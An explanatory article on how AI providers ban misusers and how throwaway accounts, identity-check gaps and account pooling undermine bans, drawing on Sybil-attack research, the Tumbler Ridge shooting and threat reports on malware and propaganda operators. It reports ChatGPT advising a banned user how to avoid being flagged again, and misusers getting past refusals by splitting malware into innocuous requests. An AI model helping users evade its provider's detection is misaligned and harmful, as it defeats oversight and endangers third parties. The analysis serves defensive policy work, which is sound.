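# Throwaway accounts and the limits of identity checks against AI misuse

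## How AI providers ban users, and why a cheap new account weakens a ban

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run their most capable AI models on their own servers and let people use them over the internet, mostly through accounts. When a company finds that a customer has used a model to write malware, run a scam or otherwise break its rules, it usually bans the customer by closing the account. It has few other penalties, though it can send a warning first and pass information to the police. It cannot take back what the model has already written.

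A provider bans an account, but the person or group misusing it can often open another. If that takes five minutes, the ban delays them by only five minutes. Returning this way is called ban evasion, and it often relies on throwaway accounts, which somebody makes or buys for brief use and abandons once the provider bans them or their credit runs out. Some hacking groups now do this on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups that cycle through accounts in bulk, partly by using free trials, to protect their work from bans. How much a ban achieves therefore depends on what the provider can learn about the person behind the account, and on how much time and money it takes to get the next one.

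### What a provider knows, and what a ban switches off

AI providers learn much more about how free chat users behave than about who they are. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects users' conversations and the name, contact details and date of birth they enter at sign-up. The user's browser or app also sends an IP address, device identifiers, the operating system and the time zone, which OpenAI uses to work out a rough location. Trusted security partners may add other information, but none of this data proves that the name is real.

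A subscriber also gives the provider payment details and a transaction history. These help because a bank or card company has usually dealt with the cardholder already, and because the same card may turn up on another account.

A ban ends access to the model for both kinds of user, but some of the account survives. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete the account and export their data, with limits on the export that depend on the violation. OpenAI reserves the right to keep data from a banned account to protect its services from fraud and abuse. Such records make account linking possible, which means inferring from payment, device, network or behaviour that several accounts have one operator. OpenAI's policy allows for this but doesn't describe how the company does it.

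Businesses and programmers mostly reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to bill the key's owner. The provider has a record of this paying customer, but thousands of people may use the customer's app without having accounts with the provider. OpenAI's privacy policy also excludes content that business customers send through the API, which is covered by their contracts instead.

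Banning an organisation's account can affect many people. Anthropic ties its warnings to the amount of violating behaviour across a customer's entire API account, so the conduct of a few end users can count against the business that serves them. It can also put an organisation on hold while a member's personal account stays in good standing. OpenAI likewise asks anyone who appeals to give both a user ID and an organisation ID. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work*, one user shared a notice cutting off access for an account that OpenAI identified by its organisation ID. The user said that they had not yet submitted anything, and that a support chat had ended with the message that OpenAI could not find the account. One forum post is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates what a mistaken ban is like for the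 user.

The model's developer knows least about a customer who comes through a cloud platform. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, and the customer's account is with AWS. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, as a general rule developers do not receive the prompts or answers and cannot enter the accounts where their models run. AWS is then responsible for looking for misuse.

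Anthropic tried to change this arrangement in June 2026 for its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to AWS's *Data retention* page from that month, customers could use the two models only if they agreed to share prompts and answers with Anthropic, for up to 30 days, for safety purposes. Businesses with sensitive data objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement for enterprise customers. Under the later rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, with exemptions for some customers, and shares none of it with Anthropic. AWS staff may review traffic that an automated filter flags.

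AWS also decides whether to cut off a customer's access. If it suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's AWS account, and it may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or fails to reply. A model's developer can only ask AWS to act. In June 2026, AWS disclosed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Anthropic can revoke access on its own only for its own customers. Closing someone's Claude account does not affect an AWS account that the same person holds unless AWS acts as well.

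### Sign-up checks and what each one proves

Providers try to limit new accounts by requiring checks before someone can open one. The checks differ in what they verify, and all of them have gaps.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read that inbox | One person can have many inboxes |
| Phone number | Someone can receive a text at that number | One person can have several numbers, and one number can serve several accounts |
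| Payment card | An issuer accepts the charge | The cardholder may not be the user, or may not know about the charge |
| Device and network signals | Two sessions share equipment or a connection | Families, offices and universities share both |
| Identity document and live selfie | The person at the camera resembles the photo on an official document | Someone else may use the account afterwards, and the person's intentions remain unknown |

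Opening a new ChatGPT account is easy. OpenAI tells people who have deleted an account that they can open another without waiting if they use a different email address. This advice is for people who left voluntarily, but a banned user fills in the same sign-up form, though OpenAI may link the new account to the banned one. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company does not generally require a phone number for ChatGPT. It does require one before a customer creates a first API key, but not for later keys. Anthropic is stricter about phone numbers. Its *Verify your phone number* says that every new Claude user must receive a text message on a phone from a supported country.

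OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse landlines and internet-telephone (VoIP) numbers, which OpenAI says it does because fraud is more common with them. Both also allow at most three accounts per number, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* and Anthropic. At OpenAI, a deleted account still counts toward the limit. The phone check therefore limits how many accounts a person can open but doesn't reliably identify them. Someone with one mobile number can open only three Claude accounts unless Anthropic agrees to unlink the number from one of them.

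Device and network signals require no action from the user, and the provider can keep collecting them after sign-up. A single signal proves little, but several are useful in combination, such as when a new account shares a connection, a device and a pattern of requests with one the provider recently closed.

The document check comes closest to tying an account to one person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for an original government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anyone verifying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Only some users face this check, for instance those who want certain capabilities or are selected by a routine integrity check. OpenAI lists failure to complete a required identity or age check among its grounds for deactivating an account.

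### The cost of a request

A simple model helps to compare these measures. Suppose a new account costs *c*, including the value of the time spent and anything paid to others for a phone number or a face, and yields *q* useful requests before the provider bans it. Each useful request then costs *c*/*q*, on top of any normal charge for using the model.

In an invented example, an account that costs $2 and lasts for 500 requests before the provider bans it adds 0.4 cents to the cost of each request, too little for most misusers to notice. If the account instead costs $30 and lasts for 50 requests, it adds 60 cents, or 150 times as much. Raising the price alone would bring the added cost to only 6 cents, and faster detection alone would bring it to 4 cents. Because the two effects multiply, a provider that moderately raises the price and speeds up detection can do better than one that puts all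 its effort into either.

Identity checks raise *c*. A phone check adds the price of a number, or a third of that price if one number verifies three accounts. A document check adds the cost of finding a person willing to show their face and papers. Detection affects *q*, but only if someone can inspect the traffic, which is why the dispute over data retention on cloud platforms matters for bans.

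Account linking lowers *q* for many accounts at once. An operator might buy 100 accounts for $2 each and run them as a single source of access, called an account pool. If the provider bans them one at a time, each after 500 requests, the operator gets 50,000 requests for $200, or 0.4 cents each. If the provider instead catches one account when each has made 50 requests, links the other 99 to it and bans them all, the operator gets only 5,000 requests, at 4 cents each, even though the provider detected only one account from its content. Linking also raises *c*, because accounts that must look unrelated cannot share cards or phone numbers.

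Whether these measures stop a misuser depends on how much the requests are worth to them. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message will give up long before the average cost per request reaches 60 cents. But someone who wants twenty answers about one planned crime needs only one account and pays at most $30, however high the average cost per request climbs. The cost model is therefore most useful for high-volume misuse. For the rare user who badly wants a few answers, all that matters is *c* and the chance that the provider notices in the first few messages.

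Honest customers also pay *c*, but they pay it once and may then send requests for years, so the amount per request is small. For example, $30 spread over 10,000 requests is 0.3 cents each. But an identity check requires more than money, and a person without an accepted document can't pass it, no matter how many requests they would have sent.

### Why one person can become many: the Sybil attack

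The difficulty of telling one person with many accounts from many people is older than AI services. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, is the classic statement of the problem. It deals with peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central server. These systems guard against bad machines by giving the same job to several machines. If one machine poses as several, it may receive every copy of the job, and the protection fails. Douceur called this forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. He argued that without a central, trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, such attacks are always possible except under conditions no large system can meet.

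The argument assumes a network in which machines get information about each other only through messages, every message arrives, and nobody can break the encryption. These conditions are more favorable than those of a real network, which makes the negative result stronger. With no authority to consult, a machine can test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for.

A system can test directly whether two identities belong to separate machines by setting a task that one machine could not do for both, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit or storing a large amount of data. Douceur proves that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest machine can pass as ten machines. He also proves that unless all the tests take place at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass any number of them. Storage is a partial exception, since the tester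 can keep asking to see the stored data, but then honest machines have little room left for anything else.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. Once attackers control enough accepted identities to supply the required number of vouchers, they can vouch for as many fake identities as they like. If the honest machines test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can collect vouchers under several names. A system could prevent this only if participants had nearly identical resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and each newcomer needed more vouchers than there are faulty machines in the system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers that mention the problem and found that about half either recommend certification by a trusted party or state the problem without offering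 a solution.

An AI provider such as OpenAI is a central authority that can decide who has an account, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But the provider does not issue its users' identities, and an email address or username does not prove who a user is. The result on tests at different times describes throwaway accounts well: if a sign-up puzzle takes a minute of effort, the same person can spend another minute tomorrow to open a second account. A check limits the number of accounts only if it uses up something the person cannot get back, and for that the provider has to rely on something scarce from another issuer, such as a phone company, a bank or a state.

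Douceur saw this kind of borrowing in some systems of his day, which identified a machine by its IP address and so relied on the organizations that issue addresses. He warned designers to keep this dependence in mind, because an unrelated change by the issuer could remove the protection, as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses threatened to do. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse internet-telephone numbers, which looks like a response to the same weakness, since a phone check limits new accounts only to the extent that phone numbers are hard to get.

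### Why free name changes make newcomers suspect

Douceur asked whether a system can tell identities apart. A year earlier, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001), an economist and an information scientist, had asked what happens to a community that can't tell them apart. Their examples were auction sites and online support groups. In one case, a woman invented illnesses for sympathy and moved to a new support group each time the old one found her out.

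In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but a player may take a new name at no cost and is then indistinguishable from a newcomer. Players occasionally make mistakes, or a few are malicious.

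Cooperation is easy to sustain when players can't change their names. They refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who misbehaved in the last, which leaves cheaters no better off. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, get a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return under a new name to be treated as a newcomer. The group could threaten to end all cooperation permanently after a single offence. That would work among players who never make mistakes, but otherwise the first accidental offence would end cooperation for everyone.

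A custom of paying dues does survive. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it, just often enough that starting again under a new name brings no profit. If a share α of the population changes each round, the average gain per player and round is 1 − α/(2 − α), against 1 with permanent names. With a tenth of the population changing, that comes to about 0.95. The central theorem is that no other stable pattern of behaviour does appreciably better, provided that the population is large, turnover is below 30 per cent, and mistakes are rare but never disappear entirely. The paper calls the distrust of newcomers an inherent social cost of easy identity changes. Innocent newcomers bear this cost because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have changed their names.

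Friedman and Resnick model equals who play a game with each other, whereas a chat service has a central provider, and they say that rules a central body can enforce should be enforced that way. Their formula gives no estimate for ChatGPT, but the incentive behind it still applies. To deter misuse, an established account has to be worth more to its holder than a new one, by at least as much as the holder would gain from misuse. If a new account immediately has everything the old one had, a banned user loses nothing. A provider can create the difference in value by withholding some capabilities from people it doesn't know, as a form of dues for newcomers.

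A provider can also charge for entry, but Friedman and Resnick show that a single fee can fail when some players are much richer than others. In their example, a given fee hurts rich players a hundredth as much as poor ones. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, a player can expect to gain about 10 from an average stay, so the poor will not pay a fee above 10. But a rich player gains an extra 1 by cheating once and re-entering, and the fee would have to be at least 100 to outweigh that. No single fee can therefore deter rich cheats without shutting out the honest poor. In the cost model, *c* is the same for everyone, but the people it has to stop are often those who can best afford it.

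They proposed a pseudonym that each person could obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary would check that the person had not had one before, but would never learn which pseudonym they used. This is possible with a blind signature, a cryptographic method in which the intermediary signs the new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The community could then ban someone for good without learning their real name. However, the intermediary still has to know who is asking, so the scheme needs the kind of trusted issuer that Douceur found indispensable.

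### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have long had to do a broader version of the identity check, called know-your-customer (KYC). They must establish who a customer is, assess the risk that the customer poses, and keep monitoring the account. The training organisation BlueDot Impact, which uses the closely related term customer due diligence, describes how an AI company might apply the idea to users of models with dangerous abilities. The company would check a document or a photo, ask what the customer wants the model for, and draw up a risk profile that defines suspicious activity for that customer. It would then monitor prompts and answers against the profile and report suspicious activity to the police. A passport check at sign-up is thus only the first step of KYC. In the cost model, the check raises *c* and the monitoring lowers *q*, so a company that checks passports but doesn't monitor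 accounts gets only the first effect. Both steps take money and time, which may keep some people and businesses from using the models at all. BlueDot Impact also points to the loss of privacy, since some people talk to an AI model as they would to a therapist, and verification would attach their legal name to what they tell it.

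## A banned user who returned: the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but she also used a second account, which the company did not find until after the attack. Nothing public suggests that she bought accounts or ran them in bulk. In the cost model, she is the rare user for whom only the effort of getting one more account matters, and opening a free ChatGPT account takes a few minutes.

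### From the first flag to the second account

OpenAI's fullest account is a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system flagged the first account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the conversations broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account in June 2025. It did not contact the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

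The Wall Street Journal reported after the attack that members of the safety team had wanted to alert the authorities. How many is unclear. In one lawsuit covered by Courthouse News, the plaintiffs say the company's leaders rejected the advice of about a dozen employees. By November, the plaintiffs' claims put the number at two reviewers, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). No court has yet tested either version.

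The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after police had publicly named her, and then shared it with them. It already had a system to detect people who try to return after a ban, including bans for violent activities, but O'Leary acknowledged that the system had missed her.

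O'Leary did not explain how the name led to the second account. Presumably that account's records contained the name or pointed to something that did. If the first account's records also contained the name, comparing the two sets of records might have connected the accounts months earlier, but OpenAI has not disclosed what either set contained.

### What is known about the second account

The letter does not state when the second account was opened or describe how it was used. In April, Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the public still did not know either, and that OpenAI had declined to answer questions about the account.

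Mark Follman, an editor at the same magazine, gave the first public description in September, after reviewing what he called significant portions of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. Using the second account, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the first account and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some of her later requests, but she often got round the refusals. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of earlier shootings.

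The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) pointed out that Follman's article does not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article. Others cannot yet check Follman's account against the records, which OpenAI is asking a court to keep sealed.

News reports generally say that Van Rootselaar set up the second account after losing the first, but O'Leary wrote only that she "had used" a second account, which leaves the order uncertain. The order matters because a check at sign-up can stop only accounts opened after a ban. If the second account already existed in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to search its existing accounts for it when it closed the first. Follman's report indicates that she used the second account after the ban, whenever she opened it. He asked whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged that account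 and got no answer.

### OpenAI's commitments and what followed

O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting returning users and prioritize "the highest risk offenders". The company would also periodically review how sensitive its automated filters are and set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It has since said it has improved its detection of repeat violators. Neither the letter nor the later statement, as Vennavally-Rao reports it, includes figures on how many returning users the system catches or how many other people it stops by mistake.

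Canadian officials have mostly pressed for information and new rules. Solomon had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa before the letter and said all options were open. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that AI companies can't be trusted to choose their own thresholds for reporting and asked for a national minimum, according to CP24. In March the province's chief coroner ordered an inquest that will also examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). After Follman's article appeared, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order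 for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The parents of a wounded girl brought a civil claim in British Columbia in March, and victims and their families sued in San Francisco in April. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised that month for not alerting the police. Thirty more suits followed in September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for them because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit, saying that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). On 18 November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 cases, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

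One of the April suits disputes that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar. According to Mother Jones, the suit calls the closure a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around, and cites an OpenAI help page on deactivated accounts that allegedly explained how to re-register immediately with a different email address. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar evaded its safeguards by opening the second account. The page's intended readers matter, because OpenAI gives similar advice to people who have deleted their own accounts. But if the page was also meant for people OpenAI had removed for discussing violence, the company was helping users do what its repeat-violator system was supposed to prevent.

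### Why one returning person is hard to match

Organised groups that return after bans tend to open many accounts, and similarities between the accounts may expose the group. A person acting alone opens one account, so the provider has to recognise her from that account alone. If she uses the free service, the provider has mainly device and network signals to compare. An amateur may not think to hide these, but she can still prevent a match by accident, for instance by replacing her phone.

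The provider can respond to weak evidence by accepting looser matches, but then it blocks more innocent people. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people sign up in a year and a matcher compares each of them with a list of banned users. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, it blocks about 100,000 of them. If 10,000 banned users also try to return and the matcher catches 90% of them, it correctly blocks 9,000. Only about one in twelve of the people it blocks had been banned, because so few of those who sign up are banned users trying to return. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

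Focusing on the most dangerous users, as O'Leary promised, shortens the list but also leaves fewer returning users to find. If only 100 people banned over violence try to return, the matcher finds 90 of them. A shorter list should produce fewer chance matches, but mistakes would have to fall from 100,000 to 1,000 just to keep the odds that a match is correct at one in twelve.

It helps if the provider lets matched users in and watches their accounts more closely, rather than blocking them on a match alone. Suppose the matcher finds those 90 dangerous users and still wrongly matches 100,000 others, and a second filter then checks their conversations for violent planning. If the filter flags 90% of the dangerous users and one in 1,000 of the others, human reviewers receive the accounts of 81 dangerous users and 100 innocent ones, which is a manageable number. This assumes that wrongly matched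 users are no more likely than other innocent users to trigger the content filter. It also leaves out people whose original ban was a mistake. If the provider had wrongly banned a crime novelist, the matcher would correctly identify the novelist on returning, and the novelist's conversations might well trigger the content filter again.

Monitoring also takes time, and the user gets some answers before anyone steps in. The provider has many chances to notice a user who stays for months, as Van Rootselaar may have done, but it may have none if the user needs only an afternoon.

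### Better account linking

To link the accounts, OpenAI needed evidence that the same person used both, but it did not need her legal name. The evidence would have been useful at any time between the ban and 10 February, if the second account was already in use.

Follman reports that the user apparently told ChatGPT about the ban herself. A filter could search for such remarks without any device or network data. Many would come from people complaining about a mistaken ban or asking on someone else's behalf, but one that appears alongside violent content is a good reason for a human to review the conversation.

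If OpenAI had found the link and only closed the second account, Van Rootselaar could have opened a third in the same few minutes. The link would have been more useful to reviewers, who would otherwise have taken the second account for a first offence. They could have read both histories together and known that she had carried on after a ban. They might also have judged her by different criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral rules "several months" before the letter, so the new rules may have been in force while Van Rootselaar was still using the second account. The link might then have led OpenAI to call the police, which could have achieved more than another ban.

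### A document check for every free account

A document check could have made the match almost certain, but only if OpenAI had verified Van Rootselaar's identity on both accounts, which meant checking the first before closing it in June 2025. If the company had begun checking new users in September 2025, for example, it would have learned who she was but not that it had already banned her. With both accounts verified, OpenAI could have looked up any other accounts she already had on the day it banned her. Matching on documents would also avoid most of the false matches in the example above, because two people rarely share a passport number.

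She could still have used someone else's account or another company's chatbot. The reviewers in June 2025 already had her conversations, and seeing her passport would not have helped them judge any better how dangerous she was. It would mainly have helped the police find her if the company had decided to call them.

The check would also have required every user to hand over a document so that OpenAI could recognise the few it had banned. O'Leary put the number of ChatGPT users in the hundreds of millions, and all of them would have faced the privacy risks of sharing a document.

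### Referral to the police at the first ban

A referral to the police in June 2025 would have required the least new information. OpenAI would have needed to judge that the conversations its reviewers had seen were serious enough, and to give the police enough details to identify the user. It would not have needed to know about or foresee a second account. An unverified name, an email address and a connection record may be enough to identify someone, since police can ask other companies for their records.

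OpenAI has in effect conceded this judgement. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the first account under its current criteria if it discovered the account today. The old threshold required credible and imminent planning, while the new criteria allow for a user who may be dangerous without having discussed a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT. If the new criteria took effect before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed for violence, without needing to link the user's accounts. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

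A referral complements a ban because it concerns the person, so it still applies when that person changes accounts. A ban on its own can even leave the provider knowing less. OpenAI could see what Van Rootselaar was asking while her first account was open, but after closing it, the company had to find her again before it could see anything more.

Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have visited her and found no grounds to act, and she had eight months to change her plans. The inquest will look at how she got the weapons, whether state systems failed and what mental health care was available. Its findings may help show what a warning could have led to.

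Lower reporting thresholds also have drawbacks. Very few people who talk to a chatbot about violence go on to attack anyone, so most of the people a company reports under looser criteria will be harmless. The base-rate problem is more serious here because a mistake means police at someone's door rather than a failed sign-up. Some people in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported.

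The plaintiffs in the California cases want the courts to recognise a legal duty to warn. McIntyre reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that obliges psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will keep deciding for itself when to call the police, unless lawmakers or another court set a rule.

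## Malware and propaganda run through disposable accounts

OpenAI linked two ChatGPT accounts to Van Rootselaar, whereas a malware developer it caught in 2025 opened a new account for every conversation. OpenAI named the malware case ScopeCreep and described it in a threat report, in which a provider publishes misuse it has detected and accounts it has banned. Threat reports are the main public source on how organised misusers handle their accounts. Some operations in these reports used throwaway accounts, as ScopeCreep did, but others produced thousands of articles from a single account.

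### ScopeCreep: one conversation per account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who was writing a Windows program that steals saved passwords and login cookies and alerts its owner whenever it infects a new machine. To spread it, the developer put a fake copy of a popular video-game tool in a public code repository. The developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned that account and opened another.

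In the cost model, *c* was close to zero, so the developer could choose to keep *q* low. Any ban would then probably hit an account the developer had already stopped using.

Many of the requests looked like ordinary programming. The developer asked ChatGPT to repair a failing web request, handle security certificates and move a server to more reliable software. A reviewer who saw only one of these conversations might have found no grounds for a ban. Other requests were suspicious even on their own, such as one for code to make Windows' built-in antivirus program ignore certain files.

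Splitting the work across accounts doesn't change the chance that a conversation is flagged, but it makes a flag less useful to the provider. Suppose the developer needs 40 conversations and an automated filter has a 5% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag is 87%, whether the developer uses one account or 40. With a single account, a reviewer who follows up the flag can read all 40 conversations and see that they add up to malware. With 40 accounts, the reviewer sees only one conversation about a certificate error. If the provider acts only when an account has three flagged conversations, it has about a one-in-three chance of acting against the single account and no chance of acting against any of the 40.

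A new account holds no record of earlier conversations, so the developer had to supply the relevant code again. This was a drawback for the developer because code can identify its author's other accounts much better than an email address can. When the malware crashed, the developer also pasted in the error messages. OpenAI wrote that this let it see the developer's tools and the live servers that controlled infected machines.

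OpenAI credits the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". It does not explain how it linked the accounts, though recurring code and server addresses are the most likely clues. It also does not disclose how many accounts there were or how long the developer had been using them. Some groups in Google's report automate their sign-ups, but nothing published suggests that this developer did.

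OpenAI banned every account it had connected to the developer and worked with the code-hosting company to take down the fake gaming tool. The takedown probably did more good than the bans, because it cut off a route to new victims, whereas the developer could replace a ChatGPT account in minutes. OpenAI believed it had caught the malware early and saw no sign that it had spread widely. But samples had already turned up on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, so the malware was probably in use. OpenAI said only that its quick response may have reduced the harm, and did not report whether the developer came back.

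### Malware developers who kept their accounts

Other malware developers used the same accounts for longer and disguised their requests instead. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another Russian-speaking operator, who used a "small number" of accounts to work on password stealers and remote-control software. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for components that each looked harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere.

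This operator left OpenAI much more to read than the ScopeCreep developer did, because the same code recurred across many conversations. The operator used proxies, servers that relay a connection and hide its origin. But OpenAI's investigators also saw evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

A Korean-language group divided its work among accounts by subject, using one for browser extensions, for example, and another for setting up private network servers. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods, which suggests a team working to a schedule. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had already described.

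A Chinese-language group that wrote phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files, was more careless. At least one of its ChatGPT accounts was registered to an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

OpenAI disabled the accounts in all three cases and shared technical details with other companies. It found no evidence that its models had given any of the groups abilities they could not have got from public sources. That is reassuring, but it also suggests that the bans could have prevented only so much, because a group that used ChatGPT only to code faster and improve its English loses only that help when OpenAI bans it.

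### Propaganda operations that came back

A covert influence operation spreads political messages while hiding who is behind them. The websites and fake social media profiles where it publishes these messages often stay online after it loses its ChatGPT accounts. If the operators return to ChatGPT and write for the same websites, OpenAI can recognise them by what they publish, even if they have changed their email addresses and devices.

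OpenAI's October report describes such a return. The company had exposed a likely Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later it announced that it had banned a new set of accounts, which wrote for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before. The operators, who appeared to work for a marketing company, now made far fewer images with ChatGPT and wrote more scripts for short videos, which they produced with other companies' tools. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, had noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. Exposure seems to have changed how the operators worked without making them stop. Their main X account still had only 172 followers in August 2025.

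An operation with likely links to Iran, which the security industry calls STORM-2035, also returned. OpenAI banned it in August 2024 and in June 2025 reported banning it again. The first time, the operators had written for websites, Instagram and X. The second time, they seemed to keep different kinds of work more carefully separated, and OpenAI found their posts only on X. These posts typically drew 150 to 350 views and no likes.

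OpenAI banned accounts connected to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines that had produced thousands of comments, most of them praising President Ferdinand Marcos or attacking his vice-president. OpenAI believes the company then tried several times to return, based on technical and behavioural indicators that OpenAI does not describe. It says large scam centres also very often start again after a ban, with small changes to avoid detection.

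The reports do not show how long any of these operators stayed away. About ten months passed between OpenAI's first action against STORM-2035 and its report of the second, and a year passed between its two reports on Stop News. These gaps are upper limits on the absences, because the operators could have opened new accounts the day after the first ban and used them unnoticed for most of that time.

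Some returns may also go unrecognised because the evidence is too weak. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably in China, that wrote posts and cartoons attacking US tariffs. One of the X accounts that published them had also shared images from a Chinese operation that OpenAI had banned in 2025. OpenAI decided this was not enough to prove a connection.

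### Moving to another company's model

If OpenAI closes someone's ChatGPT account, that person can sign up with Google or Anthropic as a new customer. Unless the companies share what they know, the second provider has no earlier account to match. The clearest published overlap involves an operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and called A2Z. In March 2025 Anthropic exposed a network that sold influence campaigns to clients, and OpenAI later linked that network to the actor behind A2Z. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI gives no dates of use, so the actor could have been using both models all along.

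There is better evidence that operators use several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a probable Russian propagandist who asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The Chinese-language phishing group had looked into automating its work with the Chinese model DeepSeek. Someone who already uses a second model can carry on with little delay when one provider closes their account.

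A refusal, like a ban, may not stop a campaign. In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. OpenAI's investigators then found a hashtag from the report on several websites, next to cartoons attacking Takaichi that hardly anyone had seen.

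The user's other documents described teams running DeepSeek and another Chinese model, Qwen, on their own machines. Anyone can download both models, so a team running its own copy has no account for a provider to close. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams worked this way. It only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user still had a ChatGPT account two weeks after the refusal.

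Some operations can also continue for a while without any AI model. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese operation that attacked Marcos, the Philippine news site Philstar found that part of the operation's network on X was still posting.

### Large operations with few accounts

The propagandist who used Gemini had only one known ChatGPT account, and used it to produce articles on African politics. These appeared on news websites under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. It began investigating after a lead from Meta.

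Anthropic found even larger operations behind single accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it reports tracing one account to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news websites. The sites looked independent, but Anthropic connected them through their shared hosting. Another account belonged to a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station. Anthropic found that operator after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

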